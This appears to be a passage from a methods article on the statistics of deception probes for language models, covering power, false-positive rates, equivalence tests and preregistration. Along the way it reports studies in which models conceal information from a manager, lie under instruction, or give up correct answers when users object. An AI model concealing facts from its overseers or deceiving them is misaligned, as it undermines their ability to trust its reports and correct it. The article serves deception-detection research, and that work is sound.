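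### Tests on six models

Hai and Li tested the law on BERT-base, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and four sizes of GPT-2, with probes for gender, race, religion and age. They wrote pairs of sentences that differed only in a demographic word, such as "man" or "woman", and mixed them with sentences about a "person", which they labelled at random.

When every sentence was informative, all 24 combinations of model and attribute had an AUROC of 1.000. When 30% of 300 sentences were informative, the AUROCs fell to between 0.67 and 0.73, below the predicted maximum of about 0.755. For each combination, Hai and Li estimated *s* from informative sentences and predicted the AUROC at nine values of *a*. The average error was 0.015 for the median combination and 0.048 for the worst.

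This is a weaker test of the theory than it may seem, because the estimates of *s* were between 8 and 40, and above about 6.6 the law hardly depends on *s*. The predicted AUROC is then ½ + *a*(2 − *a*)/2, which follows from mixing almost perfectly separable sentences with randomly labelled ones. Deception signals may be much weaker than the signals tested here.

Hai and Li tested weaker signals in simulations with known values of *s*. The law was accurate to within 0.006 when they gave the probe the best direction. Probes that had to learn the direction needed a share of informative examples 2 to 2.5 times the theoretical threshold to reach 50% power. If the same factor applies at 80% power, the threshold of 0.18 in the worked example becomes 0.36 to 0.45.

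### Type I errors on data with no signal

The formula for the null standard deviation applies to a fixed probe, but Hai and Li used five-fold cross-validation and averaged the AUROC over five random ways of splitting the data. They measured the effect by running the whole procedure on random noise, usually 1,000 times per setting. The table shows the results for the 11 settings without duplicated examples.

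| Standard deviation used in the test | Type I error rate at a nominal 5% |
|---|---|
| Formula divided by √5, as if the five splits were independent samples | 22–32% |
| Formula unchanged | 6.7–11.0% |
| Formula multiplied by 1.4 | 1.7–4.1% |

The five splits reuse the same examples, so averaging over them removes little of the noise. The double counting described earlier also made the true standard deviation under cross-validation 1.17 to 1.31 times the formula's value. Hai and Li chose the multiplier of 1.4 to cover the largest of these ratios with some margin. In another setting, they sampled more sentences than they had, which created duplicates, and even the corrected test then had a type I error rate of 12%.

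### From demographic bias to deception

A deception probe can also fail because too few of its examples contain deception. The formula needs a change for deception data, however, because usually only one class has many mislabeled examples. The "deceptive" responses may include many truthful answers from a model that ignored the instruction to lie, while the honest responses include few lies.

*Noise-tolerant fair classification* (2019) describes a general model in which each observed class is a mixture of the two true classes. Suppose that only the deceptive class is mixed, with a share *a* of real lies, and that its other responses resemble honest ones. A probe with an AUROC of *A* on real lies will then have an expected AUROC of

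½ + *a*(*A* − ½).

This extends the earlier ceiling for a perfect lie detector, for which *A* is 1. For weak signals, Hai and Li's threshold stays the same. For strong signals, impurity in one class is more damaging than the same share of neutral examples in both, because the neutral examples are no longer halfway between the classes. The table compares the two cases for a perfect detector and gives the approximate number of test examples needed for 80% power in a one-sided 5% test.

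| Informative share | AUROC, both classes impure | Examples needed | AUROC, deceptive class impure | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.595 | 228 | 0.55 | 824 |
| 30% | 0.755 | 32 | 0.65 | 92 |

A probe trained on partly wrong labels can still learn the right direction. *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (2019) recounts an earlier proof that the classifier with the best AUROC on contaminated labels also has the best AUROC on clean ones. The proof assumes that the mislabelled responses look like ordinary members of their true class. This assumption may fail for truthful answers given under an instruction to lie, since Kumar's probes apparently separated these answers from honest ones almost perfectly.

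The share of informative examples is also harder to measure for deception. Hai and Li could count demographic words, although even their "neutral" sentences carried some signal. On those sentences, the gender probes ranked professions by stereotype with AUROCs of 0.69 to 0.87. Counting lies requires evidence of what the language model believes. The statistical model also assumes that all informative examples differ along one direction, which may not be true of data that mix several kinds of deception.

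### How many examples a test needs

The same reasoning gives the sample size for any AUROC that a researcher wants to detect. For a frozen probe and equal classes, the total number of independent test examples is about

*n* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)²/(3(AUROC − ½)²).

A one-sided 5% test needs 2.487²/(3 × 0.1²), or 206 examples, 103 in each class, to tell an AUROC of 0.60 from chance with 80% power. Halving the AUROC's distance from 0.5 quadruples the number of examples needed. The table also covers a cross-validated score, using Hai and Li's multiplier of 1.4, and a search over 32 layers with a Bonferroni correction.

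| True AUROC | Frozen probe | Cross-validated probe | Frozen probes at 32 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 824 | 1,616 | 1,922 |
| 0.60 | 206 | 404 | 481 |
| 0.70 | 52 | 101 | 120 |

Related examples increase the required sample sizes. With clusters of 20 and a design effect of 6.7, as in the earlier example, the 206 independent examples become about 1,380 responses from 69 scenarios. A small training set also reduces power because it produces a worse probe, and the true AUROC in the table is that of the probe as trained.

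A researcher should do the power calculation before running the experiment, because some designs can't answer the question even with more data. Reblitz-Richardson considered using more examples to repeat an experiment on what drives refusals in Llama 3.1 8B, but a calculation from saved data showed that no feasible number would settle the question. The model already refused nearly every test request, so an intervention had almost no room to increase refusals.

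### Why 100 honest examples cannot measure a 1% false-positive rate

A test set large enough to estimate AUROC may be far too small to estimate the detection rate at a 1% detector FPR. With 100 honest responses, a threshold that flags exactly 1% flags only the highest-scoring response, so that single response determines the threshold.

The true FPR at this threshold could be quite different from 1%. It exceeds *x* only if none of the 100 responses came from the highest-scoring share *x* of all honest responses, which has probability (1 − *x*)¹⁰⁰. The true FPR therefore has a 37% chance of being above 1% and a 5% chance of being above 3%. The middle 95% of its distribution runs from 0.03% to 3.6%.

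The detection rate depends heavily on the threshold. In the earlier example of a probe with normally distributed scores and an AUROC of 0.98, the detection rate is 75% at a true FPR of 1%. A threshold set by the score of one of 100 honest responses could easily give a detection rate anywhere from 32% to 89%. Adding deceptive responses would make the estimate of the detection rate at that threshold more precise, but would not make the threshold more accurate.

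*AgentDecept* (2026) shows how sharply a probe's detection rate on real data can fall when the allowed false positive rate (FPR) is lowered. A probe for falsification by tool-using AI agents had an AUROC of 0.979. It detected 56.8% of the positive cases when the threshold allowed a 2% FPR on neutral turns, but only 18.9% at 1%.

Measuring an FPR near 1% to within half a percentage point takes about 1,500 independent honest responses at a fixed threshold. Showing with 95% confidence that it is below 1% takes at least 299, even if the probe flags none of them. Honest responses are usually much easier to collect than deceptive ones, so a study should rarely have too few.

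### Testing for absence

A researcher can use an equivalence test to establish that any effect is small, since a non-significant result does not establish that there is no effect. They first choose the smallest effect that would matter. For a deception probe this might be an AUROC 0.05 away from chance, so values from 0.45 to 0.55 would be negligible. They then run two one-sided tests, one against values above this range and one against values below it. As *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) explains, with each test at the 5% level this amounts to checking whether the whole 90% confidence interval lies inside the range.

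Suppose a probe's measured AUROC is 0.51. With 100 examples per class, the 90% interval is about 0.44 to 0.58, so the probe may still have a useful signal. With 1,000 per class, the interval is about 0.49 to 0.53, which rules out a difference from chance (0.5) of 0.05 or more. If the true AUROC is exactly 0.5, a test to rule out differences that large needs about 1,140 examples in total for 80% power.

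Researchers have to choose the range by judging which effects matter. Some studies instead report the narrowest range that their data support. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) does this for a test with more than 11,000 paired trials, where even a trivial departure from an AUROC of 0.5 would be significant. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) cautions that such a range shows which effects the data exclude, but doesn't show that the remaining effects are negligible. For one replication, the narrowest range was ±0.427 standard deviations, which the researchers called inconclusive.

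Equivalence tests also need the correct sample size. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) set an equivalence range of ±0.4 standard deviations in advance, and the 95% interval for one probe result ran from −0.334 to 0.139. The researchers called this a "bounded absence", but noted that they had calculated the interval from individual rows instead of clusters of rows with the same prompt. A design effect of 1.64 would widen the interval by 28%, enough to cross the limit. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* avoids this problem by resampling whole scenarios, and requires the 95% interval to lie within ±0.05.

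Even a valid equivalence result applies only to the probe, layer, tokens and data tested. It doesn't rule out a signal that another readout could detect.

### The verdict "unmeasured"

Many results are neither significant nor precise enough to show equivalence. These are better described as "unmeasured" than as "no signal". "Unmeasured" is also the better label when a positive control fails, however narrow the confidence interval.

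| Result | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The score is significantly above chance | There is a signal, though not necessarily deception |
| The interval lies within the negligible range, and the positive control works | Any signal for this probe is smaller than the chosen limit |
| The interval includes both chance and effects that matter | Unmeasured |
| The positive control fails | Unmeasured |

*Silent Success* (2026) makes a similar argument about automated software checks. A check that counts violations finds none if it examines nothing, so it passes if its only possible verdicts are "pass" and "violation". The remedy is to add an "unable to determine" verdict, treat it as a failure, and report how many cases the check examined. The equivalent for a probe study is to report, with every null result, the sample size and the smallest effect the study could have detected.

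An effect that a small experiment fails to detect may still be large. Reblitz-Richardson describes an experiment in which inserting reasoning in favour of a request changed none of seven refusals by GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Zero out of seven is compatible with a true rate of up to about 35% (43% by the paper's approximation), so the result was weaker evidence than it looked that the model could not be talked out of refusing. A later experiment used arguments of increasing strength, and the strongest changed six of ten refusals.

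### Missed signals and false claims

Researchers who use the usual type I error rate of 5% and power of 80% treat falsely claiming that a probe works as a more serious error than missing one that does, which may not suit deception research. Suppose a team tests 100 candidate probes, each on 100 deceptive and 100 honest responses. Ten probes have a true AUROC of 0.60 and the rest are no better than chance.

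| Type I error rate | Real signals found, out of 10 | False claims, out of 90 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 9.5 | 18 |
| 5% | 7.9 | 4.5 |
| 1% | 5.5 | 0.9 |

The 20% threshold is reasonable if the team will retest every promising probe on new data, because a false claim then leads only to another experiment, while a missed signal may never be tested again. This fits what Cooney and colleagues call the weak hope, in which lie detectors are one of several auditing tools. If a developer will rely on the probe as a monitor, a false claim is much more harmful, since the developer may drop other safeguards. The stricter threshold is then appropriate, with enough data to restore the lost power.

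Missing a signal is most dangerous when someone treats the negative result as evidence of safety. Cooney and colleagues outline how a lie detector could support the claim that a model very probably does not believe it has a harmful goal. The argument depends on the detector's false-negative rate (the share of lies it misses) and on that rate being the same in deployment. To show with 95% confidence that a detector misses fewer than 5% of lies, a researcher needs at least 59 independent, verified lies, and with only 59 the detector has to catch every one. The result applies only to the kind of lies tested.

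## Preregistration: fixing the analysis before the result is known

A sample size calculated in advance helps only if the researcher keeps to it. Suppose a researcher tests a useless frozen probe on 50 examples at the 5% level and, if the result is not significant, collects 50 more and tests all 100. The type I error rate is then about 8%, and with five evenly spaced tests it is about 13%. The rate rises because each extra test adds another chance of a false positive, even though the researcher calculates every p-value correctly.

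Preregistration is a dated record of the hypotheses, the analysis and the decision rules, written before the researcher sees the results. Choosing the layer, the label rule or the exclusions after seeing scores can inflate a probe's apparent accuracy. Hypotheses stated in advance, such as Kumar's four about how models represent deception, offer little protection if the researcher can still change the analysis afterwards.

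*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) measures how much a result can vary with choices that were not fixed in advance. The experiment tested anchoring, the tendency of an estimate to move towards a number mentioned beforehand. Combining nine models, three system prompts, five questions and a few other reasonable choices gave 2,430 versions of the experiment. On a scale where people typically score 0.3 to 0.6, the results ranged from below zero to above 1. Some of this spread reflects real differences between models and questions, but a researcher who reported only one version could have claimed strong anchoring, no anchoring or the opposite effect.

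### What a probe study has to fix

The table shows a possible plan for testing an Apollo-style probe on concealed insider trading. The sample size gives 80% power for an AUROC of 0.60.

| What to fix | Example |
|---|---|
| Datasets and exclusions | New trading scenarios, one response each; drop responses that don't answer the manager |
| Label rule | The model traded on the tip: "deceptive" if it denies having the tip, "honest" if it admits it |
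| Layers and tokens | Layer 22, averaged over all response tokens |
| Probe and regularization | Logistic regression on the instruction pairs, with the penalty on large weights chosen by cross-validation on those pairs |
| Main score | AUROC, with high scores meaning deception |
| Null | Keep the probe frozen and shuffle labels among scenarios 1,000 times |
| Correction | None, because there is one probe and one main test |
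| Sample size and stopping rule | Stop at 103 deceptive and 103 honest responses, and compute no score before then |
| Failure | *p* above 0.05, or "unmeasured" if the positive control fails |

Whoever applies the label rule and the exclusions should not see the probe's scores. The main metric should be chosen in advance because different metrics can lead to different conclusions about the same data. Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2023), in *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling*, give an example from social media. A model that predicts whether a post will be shared at least ten times can be almost 100% accurate, mainly because few posts are. A model that predicts the number of shares from the same data explains only about 35% of the variance.

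A researcher often can't name the best layer before training any probes. Hofman and colleagues propose registering in two phases, which allows for this. Before training, the researcher records the question, the data, the main score and the baselines. After validation but before testing, they record the final model and any changes to the first plan. For a probe, the researcher would record the rule for choosing a layer in the first phase and the chosen layer in the second.

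Analyses that follow the plan are confirmatory, and their p-values have the usual meaning. All others are exploratory. Their results may well be right, but nobody can say how many other analyses the researcher would have tried if these had failed. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) applies the distinction strictly. Three of its four studies have entries in AsPredicted, a public registry. The other repeated a registered design with one planned change to the prompt, but the researchers filed no entry for it and so labelled all its results exploratory.

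### Five experiments on deception, four of them preregistered

Yakov Shkolnikov preregistered Experiments 1, 2, 3 and 5 of *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, but not Experiment 4. The preregistered experiments don't use probes. Most compare the probabilities that Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B assign to truthful and deceptive answers before either model selects one. Shkolnikov applied Holm's correction within each registered family of hypotheses and set an equivalence margin of five percentage points. The paper refers readers to its repository for the full list of families.

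| Experiment | Main result |
|---|---|
| 1. Does a model told to choose an option secretly make a choice? | Its later answers were spread over all ten options, but when the prompt stated the choice, that option got about 99.9% of the probability |
| 2. Does a false answer show that the model preferred it? | No: random sampling sometimes selected a false answer when the model favoured the true one |
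| 3. Does a model conceal more from a manager who doesn't know the truth? | Yes, by 33 points for Gemma and 13 for Qwen |
| 4. Do a goal and a motive lead to concealment as reliably as an explicit strategy? | No: adding the strategy raised concealment by a further 48 and 24 points |
| 5. Does the effect in Experiment 3 depend on what the manager would come to believe? | Inconclusive |

An appendix lists each material deviation and its effect on the conclusions. In Experiment 3, Shkolnikov also planned to test whether models conceal more when concealment earns a higher payoff. The models did not answer questions about the payoff rule reliably enough, so the paper reports that comparison but does not treat it as confirmatory. The registered test of the manager's knowledge covered every payoff condition, while the effects of 33 and 13 points in the main text apply only to the neutral condition.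 These effects are also averages over two wordings of the question. Qwen's effect was 25 points with positive wording and 1 point with negative wording.

The first run of Experiment 5 failed its checks that the models had understood the scenario. Shkolnikov reported the failure, revised the materials and tried again, but one condition still didn't work. Shkolnikov fixed the design of Experiment 4 before collecting data, but settled the analysis rules afterwards. When the models reasoned before answering, they usually stated their answer before the point of measurement. Cutting off the reasoning before that statement left gaps of 36 and 29 points, which are probably too large to come from flexible analysis alone.

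### A preregistered gate for a capitulation probe

Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, studied models that give up a correct answer because the user objects. They compared each model's activations when it gave in and when it held firm on the same question, and used the average difference as a probe. To pass their preregistered gate, the probe's held-out AUROC had to reach 0.70 and exceed the mean of 20 shuffled scores by two standard deviations.

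| Model | Questions with both outcomes | AUROC at best layer | Shuffled threshold | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.5B | 17 | 0.678 | 0.686 | Fail |
| Qwen 1.5B | 61 | 0.632 | 0.580 | Fail |
| Qwen 3B | 66 | 0.617 | 0.572 | Fail |
| Qwen 7B | 75 | 0.778 | 0.574 | Pass |
| Qwen 14B | 61 | 0.720 | 0.618 | Pass |
| Llama 1B | 84 | 0.569 | 0.559 | Fail |
| Llama 3B | 84 | 0.655 | 0.603 | Fail |
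| Llama 8B | 84 | 0.710 | 0.602 | Pass |

Three of the eight models reached 0.70. Those three and four others beat their shuffled threshold, so the 0.70 requirement alone would have given the same verdict for every model.

The shuffled threshold is more lenient than it looks. If shuffled scores are normally distributed, a useless probe on one layer will exceed a threshold estimated from 20 shuffles about 3.3% of the time. But Aamir and Bin Adil reported the best of roughly 30 layers. If the layers were independent, at least one useless probe would pass about 63% of the time. Real layers are correlated, so the true rate is lower, though still well above 3.3%.

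A max-statistic permutation test would account for the search over layers without assuming a normal distribution. With 20 shuffles, its smallest possible p-value would be 1/21, or about 0.048, which is too close to 0.05 to allow a correction for testing eight models.

The published thresholds show roughly which results would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for 30 layers. If the shuffled scores average 0.5, a result must be about 2.9 standard deviations above that average. Qwen 7B is more than seven above it, while Llama 1B is only 2.3 above. Qwen 1.5B, Qwen 3B and Llama 3B are between 3.0 and 3.3 above, which is too close to call because 20 shuffles give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation.

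The 0.70 requirement applies to the measured score, so a probe whose true AUROC is exactly 0.70 would pass about half the time, and more often if the researcher picks the best layer. Aamir and Bin Adil conclude that a usable direction appears somewhere between 3 billion and 7 or 8 billion parameters. Llama 8B and Qwen 14B passed by 0.02 or less, with no confidence intervals reported, so the evidence for this conclusion comes mostly from Qwen 7B.

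They also argue that how far a direction exceeds 0.70 predicts whether removing it changes behaviour. Removing Qwen 7B's direction reduced the rate of switching to a wrong answer by 4.8 percentage points (95% interval 1.2 to 8.3). Removal had no clear effect in Llama 8B or Qwen 1.5B, but the interval for Qwen 1.5B ran from a 5.9-point reduction to a 2.1-point increase, so it doesn't exclude an effect as large as Qwen 7B's.

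The paper describes five measurement hazards, most of which an ordinary analysis plan would not mention:

- Running a model at 16-bit instead of 32-bit precision changed about one label in ten.
- Counting withdrawn answers together with wrong ones reversed a comparison between two kinds of objection for Qwen 1.5B.
- Some objections lacked a request to reconsider, and models replied to the framing instead of the question. Between 50% and 99% of apparent withdrawals were of this kind.
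- On Llama 8B, the software for intervening on activations produced repetitive loops in 13% of responses, compared with under 1% for the standard software.
- The threshold of two standard deviations worked badly for attention heads, the small components that move information between tokens. Qwen 7B's best head scored 0.840, above the max-statistic threshold of 0.821 but below its own threshold of 0.924, because its shuffled scores varied so widely.

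The last hazard is a flaw in the preregistered gate itself. Aamir and Bin Adil kept the registered verdict as their main result and also reported the verdict from a better rule, based on the max statistic.

They list six deviations from the plan. Most are harmless, such as using 200 shuffles instead of 20 for the attention heads. The most important is that they postponed a required test, removing Qwen 14B's direction, because of a preregistered spending limit. This would have been a fourth test of their claim about the 0.70 threshold. They treat results as confirmatory only for the four models named in the plan, which exclude Qwen 14B.

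### Public registries and private files

A researcher can file a plan with a public registry, which records the date, or keep it in a private file and compute the file's hash. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file into a short string that changes completely if one letter of the file changes. A reader who later receives the plan can check it against the hash. But the hash doesn't show when the plan was written, so a researcher could write and hash a plan after seeing the results. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) acknowledges this limit for its own plan, whose date appears only in a private repository.

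A private hash also can't show whether the researcher froze several plans and discarded all but one. Registries don't fully solve this problem, because researchers can keep entries private until they choose to release them. Registries do provide an independent date, though. Publishing the hash on the day of the freeze would also provide one, without revealing the plan.

Cárdenas Piepereit (2026), in *Before the Word*, preregistered the analysis in a private hashed file and states that no registry holds it. The study asked whether three small language models, given a description of an object, form an internal state that predicts its name. The original plan was to take the objects a model failed to name and compare those whose description it could still pick out with those whose description it couldn't. The second group had only five objects for one model and six for another. A stop rule then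 applied, and Cárdenas Piepereit compared the first group with correctly named objects instead.

Cárdenas Piepereit made this change after seeing the group sizes but before measuring activations with the final prompts. If that order is right, the change could not have favoured a particular result. Outside readers cannot independently check the order, and a registry entry would have helped.

The list of deviations includes a preregistered check that the first draft left out and a later version restored. Checks added after an internal review also weakened one of the preregistered results. SmolLM2's states for an object's description and its paraphrase were less consistent when the model couldn't name the object (adjusted p = 0.036). But the bootstrap interval for the difference included zero, and part of the difference was already present in the word embeddings. Cárdenas Piepereit reports the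 result as significant but not robust. Exploratory analyses can therefore help challenge a confirmatory result as well as find new results.

### Objections and sealed test sets

Preregistration allows exploration, because researchers can explore on one part of the data and register a test for the rest. This addresses the objection that probe research is still exploratory, so a fixed plan would prevent discoveries or commit researchers to bad rules. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) explored on development data, wrote down its claims with numerical limits, and then scored the test data once. Four of the 13 outcomes did not come out exactly as stated, even though it had based its predictions on closely related data.

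A harder objection to answer is that a researcher with saved activations can try hundreds of probes in minutes and then "preregister" the best one. Vaccaro discusses a related argument by the economist John Horton and colleagues, who see little benefit in registering experiments that cost a dollar and take 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that cheap experiments make undisclosed searching easier, and proposes that researchers report how many prompts and models they tried beforehand. This helps honest researchers give a full account, but others could still lie about what they tried.

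Sealing a test set makes it harder to search the data before the analysis is fixed. *Readable Is Not Steerable* (2026), a study of models of fluid flow, used code that opened three of the test sets only if the plan was committed and unmodified. A frozen script opened each set once. *Before the Choice* ran a language model on 4,800 test cases and stored the activations separately from the answers. The two were combined only after 16 predictors were frozen, and the final analysis took 30 seconds.

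A sealed test set is more convincing if someone else holds the labels, since researchers who control access to the labels can look at them early. Once the researchers have opened the set, they need new data for another confirmatory test, even if they reran the analysis because of a bug.

Replication on a new model offers better protection. If the plan was publicly registered before the model's release, outside researchers can't have searched the model's activations first. The plan would have to specify how to train the probe and choose its layer, because a probe's weights don't carry over directly to a model with different activations. The new model should also be reasonably independent of the old one. Aamir and Bin Adil point out that Meta made Llama 3.2 1B and 3B by pruning Llama 3.1 8B, so agreement among the three is weaker evidence than agreement among separately trained models.

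None of these measures removes a confound. Aamir and Bin Adil found that in all 1,499 of their matched pairs, the model gave in to one kind of objection and resisted another, so the probe could partly detect the wording of the objection. Attention heads in the first layer, which can't yet represent whether the model will give in, often beat their shuffled thresholds. An unregistered follow-up suggested that wording was not the main signal, but it did not match the questions, which introduced another confound.

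A plan can help with confounds if other people read it before the experiment. NeurIPS's *The pre-registration workshop* proposes a format in which reviewers judge a paper's experimental protocol before there are any results. It follows a 2020 pilot at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. A reviewer who noticed the mismatch between objections at that stage could still have asked for a different design.

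### Has preregistration changed results in machine learning?

The evidence on preregistration comes mostly from psychology, where studies cited by Vaccaro show that preregistered research tends to report smaller effects and more null results. This fits the idea that preregistration reduces selective reporting, although researchers who preregister may also differ in other ways.

No study appears to have compared the results of preregistered and ordinary machine learning research. *Reproducibility* (2025) notes that AI venues don't require preregistration. The closest evidence is a study of the two-phase form by Hofman and colleagues, who watched six PhD students use it while building models to predict depression in teenagers. During training, one student came to prefer a different way of filling in missing values but kept to the registered one. When asked what they would do after a disappointing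 test score, three of the six described steps that involved going back to the test data. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the form changed anyone's results.

Some preregistered studies report many failed predictions. The probe stage of *Contagious Fingerprints* (2026) did not confirm three of its four hypotheses, and the effect in the fourth was only 1.2 percentage points. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026) lists every preregistered prediction as passed, failed or impossible to score, and reports two of the seven results that it had said in advance would count against its theory. Aamir and Bin Adil predicted that, at every model size, objections would turn more correct answers wrong than wrong answers correct. The ratio of the first kind of change to the second fell from 5.0 for the smallest Qwen model to 0.7 for the largest, and they reported the prediction as false.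 Without a comparison group, we cannot tell how many of these failures would have gone unreported if the researchers had not preregistered.
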